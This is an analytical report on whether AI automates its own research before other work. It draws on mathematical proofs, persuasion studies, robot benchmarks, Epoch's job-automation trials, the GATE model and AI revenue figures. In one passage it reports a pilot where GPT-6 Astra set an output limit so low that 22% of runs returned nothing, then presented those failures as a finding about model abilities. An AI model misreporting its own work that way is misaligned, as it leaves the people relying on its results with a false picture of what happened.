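Mathematics gives little power directly, but it is a good field for dating AI progress because a computer can check the results. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). In November its AI proved a result in Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version, but that the 1,147-page written proof remains unreleased.

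The same month, Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On 2 December the company posted another of Claude's proofs, which settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

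By late 2026, AI could prove theorems that had defeated the best mathematicians. It reached this level some months after it matched experts at designing AI experiments, which is consistent with the ordering claim. The rapid series of proofs also fits the amplification claim, but it is weak evidence because mathematics is easy to score and every forecast predicts fast progress there. Only Anthropic and OpenAI could say whether automated research produced the training methods that made the proofs possible.

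### Persuasion and robots

AI became more persuasive than ordinary people before it matched AI researchers at research. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, tried to talk them into a right or wrong answer. Claude succeeded about eight percentage points more often than the human persuaders, who could earn a bonus for succeeding. They were not professional campaigners or negotiators, so the study doesn't show when AI surpasses experts at persuasion.

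In a much larger experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, a larger effect than using a bigger model or tailoring messages to the individual. A company could therefore make a model much more persuasive without a breakthrough in AI research, which is what the other-capability-first forecast requires. However, the same methods made the models less accurate, and the study measured survey answers, which are much easier to change than election results.

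AI has also become better at forging evidence. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that American adults correctly identified images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, they did so 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Robots are much further behind. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes spread over ten tasks. At that rate, it would complete three such tasks in a row only about 23% of the time. The result is still impressive for a model that wasn't built to control robots, and both the amplification-first and broad-advance forecasts need general skill to carry over to new fields.

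### Which skills reached expert level first

| Skill | People in the comparison | Has AI passed strong experts? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Elite security researchers, in Mozilla's judgement | About level by spring 2026, perhaps earlier |
| Designing AI experiments | 24 recruited experts | Yes, around the middle of 2026 |
| Proving theorems | The whole profession | Yes, by November 2026 |
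| Persuasion | Paid amateurs | Unknown; it beat the amateurs by 2025 |
| Choosing AI research goals | Experienced AI researchers | Not yet |
| Controlling robots | None | Probably not |

The order in which AI masters these fields depends on how much of each job counts. AI seems to have mastered finding software flaws a few months before designing AI experiments, although Mozilla's opinion is weaker evidence than a timed contest. If AI research also includes choosing goals, AI is already further along in both hacking and mathematics than in AI research. AI hasn't mastered a whole hacking campaign, which is a reasonable defense of the ordering claim, but by the same standard it hasn't mastered AI research either.

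The dates are therefore slight evidence against the ordering claim. A gap of only a few months would weaken the claim less, because most of the amplification from automated research could still come afterwards.

### Whether other fields have sped up

The amplification claim requires that the pace of progress in other fields changed after AI research sped up. Most of the evidence shows rapid improvement but not whether the pace has changed. For example, Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. That makes Erdil's prediction that AI will beat any game on Steam in 2027 look realistic, but it doesn't show that AI is learning games faster than it used to.

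Writing exploits is the exception, because Epoch's index has a trend to compare with. But the jump came in April 2026, when AI-led research was probably too new to have caused it. If automated research is speeding up progress elsewhere, the effect should be clearest in models developed from the summer onwards.

### Tests and real jobs

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its own employees' work. The project grew out of researcher Anson Ho's attempt in early 2026 to automate three tasks from his job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that the models failed all three, but Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

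In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, drafting short articles and planning research, and graded them by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. An employee would have had to revise or redo the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

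Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Fable 5.2 had just set an ECI record of 174, above what the earlier trend predicted. A model can therefore make exceptional progress on benchmarks and still fall short of the standard expected of an employee.

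A model that scores 65% may be much less than 65% of the way to doing the job. If a task has ten requirements and the model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten in only 1.3% of attempts. At 93% per requirement, it would meet all ten about half the time, and at 99%, about 90% of the time. Economic effects could therefore stay small for years and then arrive quickly, even if AI improves at a steady pace.

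Epoch also removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Removing such tasks suits a test of what is left for people to do. But if Epoch removes every task that AI masters, no model will meet the standard on the remaining tasks, even as AI takes over most of the work. And since Epoch is a research organisation, the failures are evidence of weak research skills as well as weak office skills, so they don't show that AI is further behind in office work than in research.

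The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare AI's work with a professional's on freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The share of projects on which AI matched or beat the professional's work rose from 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release to 15.8% for Fable 5. Some of the rise came from better software around the models.

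These results fit what Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, calls "Jagged AGI" (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He considers the newest models almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but with important gaps. That definition leaves out work with other people or the physical world, which most jobs also involve.

### The case for broad automation

Erdil and Barnett's argument, written for Epoch AI, combines claims about where economic growth comes from and how hard it is to speed up and automate research.

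One analysis of American productivity from 1988 to 2022 attributes about 0.2 percentage points of annual growth to private research and development, and estimates that public research added as much again. Output per worker grew by about 1.9% a year, so research explains only about a fifth of the growth. The analysis also estimates that 1% more labour raises output by 0.6%, about five times the effect of 1% more research. Because the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, the analysis predicts that AI will create most of its value in ordinary work.

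But the same figures imply that a small number of AI workers would add more to output by doing research than by doing ordinary work. Suppose AI workers are as good as people at everything, and research labour is one twentieth of the total. Adding AI workers equal to 1% of the workforce increases ordinary labour by 1% if they all do ordinary work, or research labour by 20% if they all do research. Output rises by a factor of 1.01^0.6 in the first case and 1.2^0.12 in the second. The last column uses a higher estimate of 0.3 for the effect of research, which Erdil and Barnett derive from other economists' work but consider poorly supported.

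| AI workers added | Output if all do ordinary work | Output if all do research (0.12) | Output if all do research (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the workforce | 1.006x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| Equal to the workforce | 1.5x | 1.4x | 2.5x |
| 100 times the workforce | 16x | 2.5x | 9.8x |

Ordinary work is the better use of AI workers when they are abundant, but research may be better while they are scarce. This calculation is rough because it leaves out equipment and the years that research can take to pay off. It also measures the benefit to society, but a company captures only part of the value of its discoveries, so it may still prefer to sell AI for ordinary work.

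Erdil and Barnett also argue that automated AI research will run short of computing power for experiments. They cite a study of American manufacturing that put σ, the ease of substituting machines for labour, at 0.7. With that value in the CES function and equal weights, unlimited research labour would speed up progress at most fivefold. But a fivefold speedup would still be enormous, and nobody knows whether factories are a good guide to AI laboratories. They also noted that automating parts of research had so far brought no dramatic acceleration. That evidence is weaker now that METR has estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

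Their remaining claim, that AI will take over many other jobs before it can do all of a researcher's, is unsettled. AI matched experts at designing experiments while failing most freelance projects, which counts against the claim, but it hasn't mastered a researcher's whole job.

Even if all of the argument is correct, it concerns economic value rather than power. An AI system that could disable a country's electricity grid might add nothing to economic output. Most of AI's revenue could therefore come from office work even if automated research determined which company or country had the most powerful systems.

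### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) turns a similar picture into an economic model. In the model, investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Training with more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of all tasks, while running AI with more of it supplies more digital workers for those tasks. The extra output pays for further investment in chips and research.

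This loop can produce accelerating growth without AI doing AI research first. Automating shops and offices is enough, if the economy invests the proceeds in more AI. An amplification-first trajectory has a shorter loop, in which better AI improves AI software directly and depends little on the rest of the economy.

Each step depends on debatable assumptions. *GATE* leaves out the supply and quality of data, and it treats software progress as a single number that has the same effect at every scale, although Gundlach and colleagues' work on transformers suggests that the effect varies with scale. *GATE* also uses a fixed set of tasks and a simple rule for automating them, so it can't show whether AI will learn research before office work. It assumes that people who lose their tasks either all move smoothly to others or all leave the workforce, but reality probably lies between these extremes.

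*GATE* leaves out productivity growth outside AI, which is its most important omission for the amplification claim. If automated research produced new drugs or better batteries, the model would not count the benefit. It also assumes a planner who invests for the good of society, whereas real companies compete and make mistakes. The model is useful for estimating how broad automation would affect the economy, but its results can't be evidence that broad automation comes first.

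### Revenue, adoption and profits

Revenue has grown faster than any other economic indicator of AI. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He favours revenue as an indicator because it is hard to game.

The growth rate of combined revenue can rise even if no company's growth rate does. Suppose one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Together they grow 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. This resembles what happened with OpenAI, which had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year, and Anthropic, which had been growing about 10-fold. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of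 2026.

Other businesses have changed less. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, although more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) describes an analysis by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, which found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were flat at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms.

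These figures are evidence against the broad-advance forecast if it means that AI should already have transformed ordinary work. They are weaker evidence against a broad advance in ability, because adoption lags behind ability. A company has to choose a tool, connect it to its records and retrain its staff, so its results may reflect a model from the year before. Real benefits can also fail to show up in profits. If every accounting firm uses AI to halve its costs, competition may force them all to lower their prices, leaving customers better off and margins unchanged.

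Revenue can understate AI use for a similar reason. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. If a company's revenue rose eightfold in a year while its prices fell that fast, it would be selling about a hundred times as much AI work.

High revenue is not necessarily evidence for broad-advance, because revenue from products such as office subscriptions to Claude helps pay for the chips used in automated AI research. Rapid sales growth could therefore come just before the acceleration that amplification-first predicts.

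Chip prices are ambiguous in the same way. Todd reports that the price of renting computing power usually falls about 30% a year but rose 30% in four months in early 2026. The rise could have come from customers having more work for AI or from AI companies having more experiments to run.

Improvements that start in AI research may also spread to other work without outsiders recognizing their source. If research agents find a better way to train models to recover from mistakes, the next model becomes better at drafting contracts, running a warehouse and operating a spreadsheet all at once. To outsiders, this looks the same as a broad advance, even though automated research caused it.

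A company could test directly whether AI's contributions to AI research speed up progress in other fields. It could train two small models with the same computing power, one using every recent improvement to its methods and the other leaving out those that AI had proposed. If the first did much better at law, persuasion and office work, the AI-proposed improvements would be speeding up progress in those fields. The test might miss improvements that matter only at large scale, but it would still be better evidence of amplification than another year of adoption figures.
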